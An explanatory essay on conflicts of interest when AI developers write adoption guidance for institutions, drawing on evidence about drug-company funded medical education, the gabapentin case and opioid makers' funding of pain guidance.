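# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the guidance institutions use to adopt their products

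## What sponsor-written guidance is and how it can mislead

Schools, hospitals and government offices that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) need advice on which tasks suit it, how staff should phrase their requests, what they must check and what they should keep away from it. Much of this advice comes from AI developers, meaning companies that build and sell AI models or products based on them. They publish prompt guides and implementation kits, pay for staff training, and issue model cards, which set out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Here, guidance means any document, course or standard on whether and how an institution should use a product, and a sponsor is a company that writes, pays for or supplies guidance about a kind of product it sells.

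The same arrangement arose earlier in medicine. Drug companies have long paid for courses that doctors take after qualifying, and researchers have studied the consequences for decades. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI, starting with the term "conflict of interest", which people often hear as an accusation but medical writers use in a narrower sense.

### Conflict of interest

In a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave medicine its usual definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions under which a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. Thompson later sat on a US Institute of Medicine committee that reworked the definition for a 2009 report. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying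 and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of that report, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

A school's primary interest is what pupils learn, and a hospital's is the health of patients. Secondary interests include money, promotion, prestige and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because officials can count it, but it is not necessarily more corrupting than ambition. A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so saying that a company or a doctor has one is not a judgment of their honesty.

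Even organisations that write medical guidelines do not always define a conflict of interest as a risk. *A cross-sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that only 19 of the 54 guideline manuals that dealt with disclosure defined the term. The American Academy of Family Physicians defined it as conditions in which judgement "is unduly influenced". That wording requires actual influence, so a panel member who feels uninfluenced could sincerely report no conflict. Two American heart associations prefer to speak of relationships with industry, the sort of phrase that the 2009 committee had criticised for obscuring the risk.

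The legal scholar Rodwin argues that a buyer and a seller have conflicting interests, which is different from either having a conflict of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), Rodwin writes that Thompson and the Institute of Medicine had drifted from the legal concept, which grew out of the law on trustees and others who manage someone else's affairs. In law, a conflict of interest requires an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and an incentive or loyalty that pulls the other way. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) similarly limits the problem to people who make expert judgements on behalf of others who rely on them.

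By that test, an advertisement for an AI tutor involves no conflict of interest, since everybody knows who the copywriter works for. A developer's course for teachers on using AI well with pupils is different, because it presents the developer's judgement about what is good for children, and teachers take it as instruction. The head teacher who adopts the course also has a legal duty to pupils, and may carry the seller's judgement into her own decisions. So the term fits guidance better than it fits ordinary selling, even on the stricter reading.

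### Bias, fraud and error

A conflict of interest is different from bias, which *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes as an inclination to favour certain viewpoints or to weigh evidence in a certain way. A conflict raises the risk of bias, but a person who has one can still judge fairly, and a person with no money at stake can be biased, for instance by enthusiasm for a pet theory. Rodwin warns against stretching the term "conflict of interest" to cover every such enthusiasm, because then every possible source of bias would count.

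Fraud is an act. US rules on publicly funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) restates that honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. Thompson (2009) writes in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that once money has distorted a judgement, the matter has become a different kind of offence, possibly negligence, misconduct or bribery. The 2009 committee took the same view and added that such offences call for different procedures from those for conflicts of interest.

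The Office of Research Integrity advises investigators who must tell error from fraud to look for a pattern and ask whether most of the mistakes moved the data towards the hypothesis. Readers of a sponsor's guide can apply the same test. Mistakes both for and against the product suggest carelessness, but if every mistake favors the product, the guide deserves closer scrutiny, even though the slant may be unintentional.

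Some critics would judge the work itself and ignore the circumstances in which it was produced. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, whom Rodwin discusses, has argued that the conflict-of-interest label deprives researchers of a judgement on the merits. The 2009 committee replied that many people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This reply applies especially to AI in schools and clinics, where few buyers can test a model themselves before they sign a contract.

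### Who controls the guidance

Sellers have more say over some guidance than over other guidance, and four arrangements cover most cases.

The seller may write the guidance itself, as with the dosing line inside a detergent bottle's cap or an AI developer's own prompt guide. It may also pay someone else to write it. A maker of food mixers might commission a recipe booklet from a well-known cook, who chooses the recipes freely but is unlikely to include many that don't need a mixer. Or a separate body may issue the guidance under its own name while the seller funds that body or has employees on its committees. An example would be a sleep council, funded by mattress makers, that advises households how often to replace a mattress. Independent guidance comes from authors and funders who gain nothing from the sale, such as a consumers' association, funded by its members' subscriptions, that buys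 washing machines in ordinary shops and tests them.

As the seller's direct control decreases along this range, readers also get less warning of the seller's interest in the advice. People know the detergent cap isn't neutral advice, but the sleep council's leaflet carries no brand, so a reader has to look up who pays for it.

The terms behind the labels also matter more than the labels themselves. They include who chose the topic, whether the sponsor can see, change or stop the draft, and whether the sponsor will decide on next year's money. The 2009 committee thought a research contract less risky when a university had checked it for data access, sponsor review and publication rights. It also thought long-term funding of a course more likely to exert influence than a single grant, and observed that teachers have less room for unnoticed bias in more conventional subjects. Advice on using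 AI in a classroom or a ward has few conventions yet, so its writers have a great deal of room for such bias.

Independence is no guarantee of quality. An independent author can be out of date, or can have tested the wrong version.

### How true statements mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper classes it as deception, but distinguishes it from stating falsehoods and from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information. A sponsor's guide can leave the same false impression without anyone intending to deceive, because people who build a product naturally think about what it does well. In either case, checking whether each sentence is true will not catch the problem. The problem tends to enter a guide at five points.

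The choice of topic comes first. A course on writing better prompts starts from the premise that staff will use the tool, and doesn't cover whether they should. Choosing a topic also means choosing what to measure, since a study that reports one outcome leaves out the others. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of medical AI that report accuracy and similar scores, which average over all patients and don't show whether any patient did better. Part of the reason is convenience, since cholesterol is easy to record, while measuring strokes, amputations and quality of life takes long trials. The paper cites a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials used one of these harder-to-measure outcomes as their main one. That figure covers diabetes trials in general, so the habit is not limited to AI.

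Guidance can also mislead by leaving out a comparison. "Teachers plan lessons faster with the assistant" may be true, but the claim is incomplete without the alternative, which might be a rival product, a shared folder of good lesson plans, or no new product at all. A seller has the least reason to run the last of these comparisons. Khan and colleagues list baseline comparisons among the things that medical AI studies often lack. One remedy they suggest is to compare a system's output with the decisions that physicians had already made in the clinic.

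A guide can mislead about harms without making a false statement. It may give figures for benefits but cover harms with a phrase such as "AI can make mistakes", leaving readers unaware of how often mistakes happen and what kind they are. The published research may also be skewed, and an honest author who summarises it will reproduce the skew. Khan and colleagues cite a 2009 article in which Chalmers and Glasziou blamed waste in health research partly on over-reporting of positive results and under-reporting of negative ones.

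Generous defaults recommend using more of a product than necessary. The advice on a detergent cap to use detergent is sound, but the seller benefits from a higher fill line. With a drug, the quantity at issue is the dose and the length of treatment. With AI, a generous default might be a recommendation to begin every task with the assistant, buy a licence for every employee, or choose the largest model for work that a small one could do.

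Problems of timing are the hardest to detect by reading the guidance itself. Advice published in a product's launch month may fairly reflect what was known then and still be in use two years later. AI developers replace their models often, so a test result can describe a version that no customer still uses. A company can also delay publishing bad news while releasing good news immediately. The 2009 committee listed late publication of findings among the practices that damage professional integrity.

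### "Saves 10 minutes"

A small calculation shows how much a true sentence can leave out. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a developer's guide for hospital offices carries the claim that an AI assistant saves 10 minutes on each letter. Call that saving *s*. Somebody must read each draft against the patient's record, which takes *c* = 3 minutes. Some drafts contain an error, and putting one right takes *h* = 60 minutes of phone calls and rewriting. If the share of drafts with an error is *p*, then

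net minutes saved per letter = *s* − *c* − *p*·*h* = 10 − 3 − 60*p*.

| Error rate *p* | Average repair time per letter | Net minutes saved per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 12% | 7.2 | −0.2 |
| 20% | 12 | −5 |

The gain falls to zero when *p* = (*s* − *c*)/*h* = 7/60, or about 11.7%. The claim "saves 10 minutes" is true in every row of the table, but it omits the figure that determines whether the office should buy.

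The same calculation shows the effect of other omissions. If an ordinary template would save 5 minutes a letter with no errors and no extra checking, the assistant beats it only when 7 − 60*p* is greater than 5, which means an error rate below about 3.3%. An office that compared the assistant with nothing would set the threshold more than three times as high. The default use that guidance recommends matters too. If half the letters are simple, with errors in 2% of drafts, and half are complicated, with errors in 20%, using the assistant on everything saves an average of 0.4 minutes per letter. Using it only on the simple ones saves 5.8 minutes on each of those, or 2.9 minutes averaged over all the letters. Guidance that recommends using it on everything would still save the office time, but would lose most of the possible saving.

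The formula itself favors the product. It assumes that checking catches every error and that the only harm from an error is lost staff time, but the harm from a wrong dose that reaches a patient can't be measured in staff time.

However, a scrupulous developer could not simply print the right answer, because it can measure *s* across many customers, but *c*, *p* and *h* depend on a particular hospital's records, staff and rules. It could fairly print the list of things to measure, along with its own error rates and the conditions under which it found them.

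### The case for company guidance

The maker usually knows the product best. Its engineers have seen which inputs made it fail, and they know which settings matter and what changed between versions. Much of this is hidden from outsiders. The gap in experience can be very wide in medicine. The National Academies report cites estimates from the early 2000s that a new drug took an average of 15 years and more than $800 million to discover and develop, so by the time a doctor could prescribe it, the company had worked with it longer than anyone else. Thompson would consider barring a researcher who holds a drug's patent from leading its trial while still letting that researcher advise on dosage and administration, and the 2009 committee accepted that the inventor's help may be necessary for safe use.

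Companies are also often the first to publish guidance on their products. When a product launches, independent evaluators still need access, money and time, so for some months the realistic alternative to the maker's manual may be guesswork by staff. Sellers and buyers largely share an interest in safe operation, because failures drive customers away. Their interests diverge on whether to use the tool, how much to use it, and what it should replace. A company's manual is therefore likely to be more dependable on file formats and known faults than on how many licences a school needs.

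Rodwin describes a comparable trade-off in law, which sometimes lets a person with a conflict of interest go ahead if a ban would stop a particularly valuable activity, the other party can protect itself, and that party consents after full disclosure of the conflict. Certain broker-dealers, who perform a valuable service by making markets, operate on those terms. For AI guidance, the hardest condition to meet is that the other party can protect itself. A large hospital with its own data team can check a developer's figures on its own letters, but a small school district usually has nobody to do it.

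## Drug-company courses for doctors

Doctors ought to be better than most buyers at protecting themselves from a seller's advice, because they train for years, can read a clinical trial, and know that drug companies want to sell drugs. American doctors must take courses after qualifying to keep their licences, and drug companies have paid for much of this continuing medical education (CME). *Pharma and CME* (Fletcher, 2008) puts the companies' share at about $1.5 billion in 2006, or 60% of the programmes' income.

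Drug companies also reach doctors in other ways, and researchers often study these together with courses. Sales representatives visit clinics, buy lunch and leave free samples. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) cites figures showing that in 2012 American companies spent about $15 billion on face-to-face promotion and $2.1 billion on conferences and other educational events, and gave away samples worth $5.7 billion. The evidence about free lunches is much better than the evidence about lectures, but it doesn't necessarily apply to lectures, which may influence doctors in quite different ways.

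### The early studies

Bowman, in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding* (1986), recorded what lecturers said in two courses on calcium channel blockers, a group of blood-pressure drugs. A different drug company had funded each course, and the university had guidelines meant to prevent bias. The sponsor's drug received 31% of all drug mentions in one course and 60% in the other. In both courses, lecturers were more likely to describe the effects of the sponsor's drug as positive, and in the few direct comparisons between drugs, the sponsor's usually came out better.

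Three brands (Procardia, Cardizem and Calan) competed in this market, so 31% is close to an equal share. Anyone who only counted mentions would have judged that course balanced.

Company-funded courses may affect what doctors prescribe. Bowman and Pearle (1988), in *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, surveyed the 374 doctors who attended three courses, each funded mostly by one company. The doctors estimated their own prescribing just before the course and again six months later. The detailed results appear in *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008), a post on the Carlat Psychiatry Blog, a psychiatrist's blog that campaigned against industry funding. After the course sponsored by Procardia's maker, Procardia's share of new prescriptions in its drug group rose from 47.9% to 53.5%. After the course sponsored by Cardizem's maker, Cardizem's share rose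 from 31.4% to 50.1%, and Procardia's fell to 29.3%. The two courses covered the same subject at the same university, and Bowman and Pearle thought the drugs differed only modestly in benefits, side effects and cost.

These appear to be the two courses whose lectures Bowman analysed in 1986. If so, the larger shift followed the course that mentioned the sponsor's drug and its rivals equally often, because Bowman and Pearle reported that only Procardia's course mentioned the sponsor's drug more often.

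The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group, and the doctors reported their prescribing from memory. Many never returned the second questionnaire, and the researchers could match before and after answers for only 121 people, all from the Cardizem course. Bowman and Pearle suggested that the rise could have come from slanted lectures, sales representatives at the event, calls from representatives afterwards, a wider advertising campaign, or goodwill towards a company that had paid for a good course. They could not separate these effects with their data.

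Orlowski and Wateska, in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), used a hospital pharmacy's stock records rather than memory to track two drugs. The hospital could give these drugs only by drip to its own patients, so the records captured their use. The drugs' makers had invited doctors from the hospital on all-expenses-paid trips to sunny resorts for a symposium on each drug. Orlowski and Wateska tracked use for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after. Average use of drug A rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of drug B from 34 to 87. Use in other large American hospitals followed a significantly different pattern over the same period.

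They also interviewed ten doctors invited to each symposium. Most of those who went believed that such a trip would not alter their prescribing.

The study is famous for that finding, but it covered twenty doctors at one hospital. It can't separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of the holiday, and both drugs were new, so their use might have risen anyway.

*When Pharmaceutical Manufacturers' Employees Present Grand Rounds, What Do Residents Remember?* (Spingarn, Berlin and Strom, 1996) compared trainee doctors who had heard a drug company's employee lecture on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, with colleagues who had missed the talk. Those who attended were more likely to choose the company's antibiotic. This was the right choice for some serious forms of the disease, but they also tended to choose it for milder disease, where a simpler drug would have been enough.

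### What the reviews could and could not add

Because the individual studies were so small, reviewers collected them to learn more. *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Wazana, 2000) covers 29 studies of contact between doctors and drug companies. Sponsored courses highlighted the sponsor's drugs more than other courses did, and doctors who attended them or accepted travel money for symposia later prescribed more of the sponsor's products. However, *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* (Carlat Psychiatry Blog, 2008) counts only two of the 29 studies as dealing exclusively with accredited courses. Most of the others were about sales visits, gifts and attitudes.

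Ten years later, Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies*. In 38, doctors with more exposure to company information prescribed the companies' drugs more often, while 13 found no link. Of the ten studies that examined the quality of prescribing, five linked company information to worse prescribing, four found no link, and one had mixed results. Spurling and colleagues found no evidence of net improvement, though they allowed that prescribing might sometimes improve. They excluded courses funded by unrestricted grants, where the company pays but formally leaves the content to someone else, so their review offers little evidence about an arrangement that much accredited education uses.

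*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) covers only practising doctors and contact aimed at them personally. Of its 19 studies, 15 consistently linked contact to more prescribing of the promoted drug, poorer prescribing or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Six studies had data that could be combined, giving an odds ratio of 2.52. If a drug gets one in five of the prescriptions it competes for, its odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.52 gives odds of 0.63, which is a share of 0.63/1.63, or about 39%. If contact with the company caused a change of that size, it would nearly double the drug's share.

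There are good reasons not to read the figure that way. Brax and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and only four of the 19 studies covered sponsored courses or travel to them. Two of these were the studies by Bowman and Pearle and by Orlowski and Wateska. The third, a 1994 study at a Cleveland hospital, found that doctors who had taken a company's money to attend a symposium had 7.9 times the odds of asking the hospital to stock its drugs. The margin of error ran from 1.1 to 55.6, too wide to show much more than that the odds were higher. The fourth was an online survey of German doctors with a response rate of 11.5%. Those who said they never went to sponsored courses prescribed generic drugs 83% of the time, against 76% for everyone else, but doctors who distrust companies probably avoid both their courses and their brands.

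Brax and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of courses, gifts and sales visits. But they had only six studies across the three categories, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The most consistent results come from research on payments. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. In 30 of the studies, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing, higher costs or more use of branded drugs. The other six had a mixture of positive and null results, and none had only null results. Larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing in all 25 studies that tested for this. The reviewers thought this pattern suggested a causal relationship, but they rated 21 of the 36 studies at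 serious risk of bias and warned that journals might have published fewer of the null results.

Payment data are a poor guide to courses, partly because the payments are mostly meals. US law also requires companies to report what they give to doctors, but not money for a course if they neither choose nor pay the speaker, as Citeline's *CME Funding Not Reportable Under Sunshine Law, But Bias Debate Continues* explains. The large databases behind the payment studies therefore leave out a good part of course funding.

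### Which doctors do companies choose?

Sales teams with limited budgets offer lunches first to doctors who have many suitable patients and already think well of the drug. Those doctors would prescribe more of it than their colleagues even without the lunches. This selection problem affects nearly all the studies above.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose a company invites doctors who write 20 prescriptions a month for its drug, and ignores doctors who write 10. Six months after the course, the invited doctors write 24 and the ignored ones 11. A researcher who compares the two groups at that point finds that the invited doctors prescribe 118% more. A researcher who looks only at the invited doctors, before and after, finds a rise of 20%. But the ignored doctors also increased their prescribing, by 10%, with no course at all. If the invited doctors would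 have followed the same trend, then

effect of the course = (24/20) ÷ (11/10) − 1 = 1.2 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or about 9%.

Even 9% is too high if the company was good at spotting doctors who were about to prescribe more anyway.

DeJong and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), studied 279,669 doctors. Compared with doctors who had received no meals, those who had received a single meal from a company had between 1.18 and 2.18 times the odds of prescribing the promoted drug over its rivals, depending on the drug. They adjusted for several differences between the doctors, but still described the result as an association, not cause and effect.

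Carey and colleagues linked the federal record of payments to doctors from 2013 to 2015 to the prescriptions of a random 20% of patients in Medicare Part D, the public drug insurance for elderly and disabled Americans. To keep doctors who had always favored a drug from inflating the result, they compared each doctor's use of the drug with that doctor's earlier use of it. Prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors had been moving in the same direction before the payment, and it diverged in the month the payment arrived.

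One payment to a doctor had a fairly small effect, raising spending on the company's drug by $121, or 4%, over the following year. The effect peaked after about six months and then declined. Carey and colleagues estimated that companies earned $2.64 for each extra dollar they spent on payments. Four-fifths of the payments were worth less than $20, and food and other small payments accounted for most of the effect.

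Carey and colleagues list estimates from other economists who accounted for how companies select doctors and found larger effects for particular drugs. Mizik and Jacobson (2004) and Shapiro (2018) studied sales visits, while Agha and Zeltzer (2019) studied small payments. Grennan and others (2018) used some hospitals' bans on sales representatives. A ban determines whether a doctor gets company lunches regardless of what the company thinks of that doctor, so it is a useful stand-in for random assignment.

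| Researchers | Contact | Drugs | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | One payment, usually a meal | All promoted drugs in Medicare Part D | 4% in spending over a year |
| Mizik and Jacobson | Sales visits | Three drugs | 3.6% to 11.8% in new prescriptions over six months |
| Agha and Zeltzer | Small payments | Blood thinners | About 10% |
| Shapiro | One sales visit | An antipsychotic | 14% over a year |
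| Grennan and others | A meal | Statins (cholesterol drugs), prescribed by cardiologists | About 70% |

The range from 4% to 70% is wide, perhaps partly because the drugs differ. Cardiologists choosing among similar statins can switch easily, whereas Carey and colleagues averaged over everything companies promoted, including products that were hard to sell. They also found that a payment from a rival partly cancels the effect of the first company's, and that payments have more effect in markets where few companies are paying. The five estimates make it very likely that small favours from companies change prescribing. They also make an effect of courses plausible, but none comes from a study of courses.

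The effect on patients' health is less clear. None of the 19 studies that Brax and colleagues reviewed measured it. Carey and colleagues graded the drugs in three large classes by effectiveness and found that paid doctors moved to slightly less effective ones, but the decline was less than about a hundredth of a standard deviation, too small to matter clinically. When a drug lost its patent, paid doctors switched patients to the cheap generic as quickly as unpaid doctors did. But they also tended to move patients to extended-release versions still under patent, which usually cost much more and whose only advantage is convenience.

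On that evidence, the harm from the average payment falls mainly on whoever pays for the drugs, though an average can hide bad cases. Most research has looked at swaps between drugs that work about equally well, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, and a biased choice between such drugs can't do much damage. Some promotion is also informative. Carey and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which marketing mostly informed doctors for the first 6 to 14 months of a drug's life and mostly persuaded them after that.

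The selection problem remains. Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians*, reviewed ten American studies of painkillers. In 38 of 44 comparisons, drug-company payments or other contact were associated with more prescribing or higher spending. In the other six, limits on marketing were associated with less prescribing. The researchers still named unmeasured differences between doctors as a main concern.

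### What doctors noticed

Defenders of sponsored courses have different evidence, which comes from the doctors who attend them. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which accredits American courses, commissioned Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia to review the research in 2008. They concluded there was no evidence "to support or refute" the claim that company money biases courses, according to the trade magazine MM+M (2008).

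The Carlat Psychiatry Blog objected strongly. Cervero and He had set aside Wazana's 29 studies partly because none measured effects on patients, but they had been asked whether courses were biased, and a biased course might well harm nobody. They had also discounted Bowman and Pearle's results because some of the explanations for them, such as sales representatives at the event, described practices that newer rules forbid. That second reason has some merit, since the studies of 1988 and 1992 came before the current rules and nobody had repeated them under those rules. But "no evidence" is too strong, because the literature included Bowman's count of what lecturers said, and Bowman's university already had rules against slanted content.

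The accreditor also had a secondary interest, because the providers it accredits relied largely on company money. That doesn't make its reviewers wrong, but both sides had something to defend, since the blog's author was campaigning to end the funding.

Unlike Bowman's count, surveys of attendees have found little perceived bias. At the Cleveland Clinic, Steven Kawczak and William Carey analysed evaluation forms from 346 courses and other activities with 95,429 participants in 2007. According to *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference*, a post on Policy & Medicine, a blog that defends industry funding, participants judged activities free of commercial bias 98% of the time when no company had paid, 98.5% when one had and 98.3% when several had. *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues,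 2010) used a similar question for 213 live programmes run by the University of California, San Francisco, and also found little reported bias. *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*, by Cervero and Gaines, updated the 2008 review for the same accreditor. According to Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME* (2014), it found that doctors perceived bias in 3% to 5% of cases, whether or not a company had paid. The accreditor's report also called for rigorous studies of whether the bias exists.

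The largest survey, *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, did find a gap. It drew on more than a million evaluation forms from online courses. After company-funded courses, 0.84% of doctors reported bias, almost twice the 0.48% who did after other courses. But it took a million forms to detect the difference, and more than 99% of doctors reported no bias after either kind of course.

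Perceived bias is a weak measure of actual bias. A doctor who attends one lecture on blood-pressure drugs has no other lecture to compare it with, and the 31% course shows that a slanted lecture can look balanced. The doctors in Orlowski and Wateska's study who flew to resorts expected no change in their prescribing, but use of the two drugs rose threefold and two-and-a-half-fold. People also judge their own course more favorably than courses in general. *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says* (Krupa, 2011) reported a survey of 770 doctors and other health workers in which nearly 90% thought company funding could introduce bias, but only 15% wanted to end it.

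Doctors also can't see which courses were never offered. Van Harrison, who ran continuing education at the University of Michigan's medical school, told American Medical News (2004) that course subjects were "biased toward topics related to medical products with a high financial yield" because organisers could get company money for them. Even if every course on a profitable disease were balanced, doctors would still hear too little about diseases whose treatments are cheap.

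The surveys are some evidence that company-funded lectures were not crude sales pitches, since hundreds of thousands of doctors would presumably have noticed if they had been. But the providers surveyed may be better than average. MM+M pointed out that three recent surveys covered only three of about 700 providers, and that the Cleveland and San Francisco organisers screened their courses more rigorously than most.

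A better argument for the courses is that doctors learn from them. Pink Sheet's *Medical Education Shows Impact On Prescribing Behavior, Survey Says* summarises a study by the firm CE Outcomes, which found that doctors who took part in a programme were 55% more likely than comparable doctors to make decisions in line with the evidence-based advice it covered. The selection problem applies here too, because conscientious doctors are more likely to attend. But if courses can teach good practice, they can also teach doctors to prefer the sponsor's drug, and the same lecture may do both.

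### Gabapentin

Attendees can't see who chose the lecturer or what the sponsor hoped to gain, but one sponsor's internal documents became public through a lawsuit by David Franklin, a former employee. The sponsor was Parke-Davis, which sold the epilepsy drug gabapentin as Neurontin. *The Promotion of Gabapentin* (Steinman, Bero and colleagues, 2006) examines these documents, most of which date from 1994 to 1998.

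The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved gabapentin in 1993 only as an addition to other drugs for some forms of epilepsy. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use, but a company may not promote it for those conditions. An independent lecturer at an accredited course could discuss off-label uses freely. This made courses unusually valuable to Parke-Davis, because far more people have chronic pain, migraine or bipolar disorder than have epilepsy.

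The company started by recruiting local champions among doctors and cultivating prominent specialists who could speak well of gabapentin to their colleagues. It also paid doctors to attend advisory boards and "consultants' meetings". When the US Department of Justice announced the settlement in 2004, it said that these events included trips to Hawaii, Florida and the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, and that the guests heard presentations on off-label uses and did little or no consulting.

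Parke-Davis also paid for accredited courses, but outside firms organised them, so doctors saw an educational event under another organisation's name. According to the Justice Department, the company had extensive input into the topics, speakers, content and participant list. On at least one occasion, when a speaker planned to make unfavourable remarks, it planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits.

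Parke-Davis used research grants for the same purpose. It encouraged "key customers" to take part in studies, and used one large study partly to build market share. It also paid communications firms to develop articles for medical journals and planned to suppress unfavourable results, so even an independent lecturer who relied on the journals could have repeated some of the company's message.

Steinman and colleagues cautioned that the documents may give an incomplete picture because Franklin's side had submitted most of them. The documents are strong evidence of what the company intended, but they don't show how many prescriptions each step produced. The off-label message was not wrong in every case. In 2002 the FDA approved gabapentin for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, but a controlled trial found that it did no better than a placebo for bipolar disorder.

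Franklin had sued in 1996 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims on public money and keep part of what is recovered. He argued that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for prescriptions it should not have covered. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, the parent of Parke-Davis, agreed to plead guilty and pay $430 million, including a criminal fine of $240 million. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Neurontin's sales in 2003 were about $2.7 billion, so the whole penalty was less than two months of the drug's sales. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, said the conduct predated the purchase.

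Kaiser, a large American health insurer, then sued Pfizer for the cost of off-label prescriptions it had covered. To win, Kaiser had to show that the marketing had caused doctors to write them. It relied partly on an economist's statistical analysis of promotional spending and prescriptions over time. A jury found for Kaiser in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld an award of $142 million in 2013.

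## Opioid prescribing advice funded by painkiller makers

Opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, relieve severe pain and can cause addiction. Companies that sold them paid for lectures and resort trips, much as Parke-Davis had done for gabapentin. They also gave money to organisations whose advice doctors find harder to dismiss, such as professional societies, the body that accredits hospitals and the association of the state boards that license doctors. Critics later accused one company of influencing the World Health Organization (WHO) as well.

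That company was Purdue Pharma, which launched OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. American deaths from opioid overdoses rose from 8,050 in 1999 to 84,411 in 2022, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*, and drug companies have faced more than $50 billion in settlements. Heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl now cause most of the deaths, but prescriptions grew first.

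### Two pain societies

In 1997 the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society published a four-page consensus statement, *The Use of Opioids for the Treatment of Chronic Pain*. Its committee wrote that patients who take opioids for pain have a low risk of addiction, that dangerously slowed breathing is usually brief and mostly affects patients new to the drugs, and that most opioids have no fixed upper dose. The statement cites no study for any of these claims and doesn't name a funder.

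Much of the rest is ordinary good practice. The committee told doctors to examine the patient fully before trying an opioid, explain the risks, review progress regularly, watch for misuse and keep records. It also warned readers not to take the statement as support for careless prescribing.

J. David Haddox chaired the committee, and Russell Portenoy, a leading advocate of opioids for long-term pain, was its consultant. Lawsuits against opioid makers later alleged that Haddox was a paid speaker for Purdue at the time, and he went on to become a Purdue executive. Portenoy told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2012 that he had given many lectures about addiction in the 1980s and 1990s that weren't true. This doesn't prove that Purdue paid for the statement. A US Senate report found that five opioid makers gave the two societies about $2.2 million between 2012 and 2017, but that period began 15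 years after the statement.

The evidence in 1997 was thin. People who called addiction rare often relied on a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had searched the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one dose of an opioid, and found four documented cases of new addiction, or about 0.03%. Those patients took the drugs in hospital, often briefly, so the letter couldn't show how often people become addicted when they take opioids at home for years. Leung and colleagues, in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), found 608 later citations of it. Of these, 439 used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. A 1986 report that Portenoy co-wrote on long-term opioid use for pain not caused by cancer covered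 38 patients.

Jovey, Ennis and colleagues then adapted part of the societies' statement for the Canadian Pain Society in *Use of opioid analgesics for the treatment of chronic noncancer pain*. Portenoy was among the reviewers. The two American societies later commissioned a systematic review for a new guideline, *Clinical guidelines for the use of chronic opioid therapy* (2009). The guideline panel acknowledged that the evidence was limited and that the harms could be serious, but concluded that long-term opioids could help carefully selected and monitored patients.

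### Purdue's education programmes

Purdue funded more than 20,000 pain-related educational programmes between 1996 and July 2002, or about 250 a month, according to *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion*, a 2003 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress. The company ran some itself and supported others with grants, including hospital talks and seminars that earned doctors their compulsory education credits. *Pills and the damage done* mentions a 2007 American Medical Association training course on pain that a Purdue grant had paid for.

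Purdue also held more than 40 conferences, usually at resorts, to train speakers who would then address their colleagues. Over 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses attended at the company's expense. By mid-2002 its list of speakers included nearly 2,500 doctors, of whom more than 1,000 were active.

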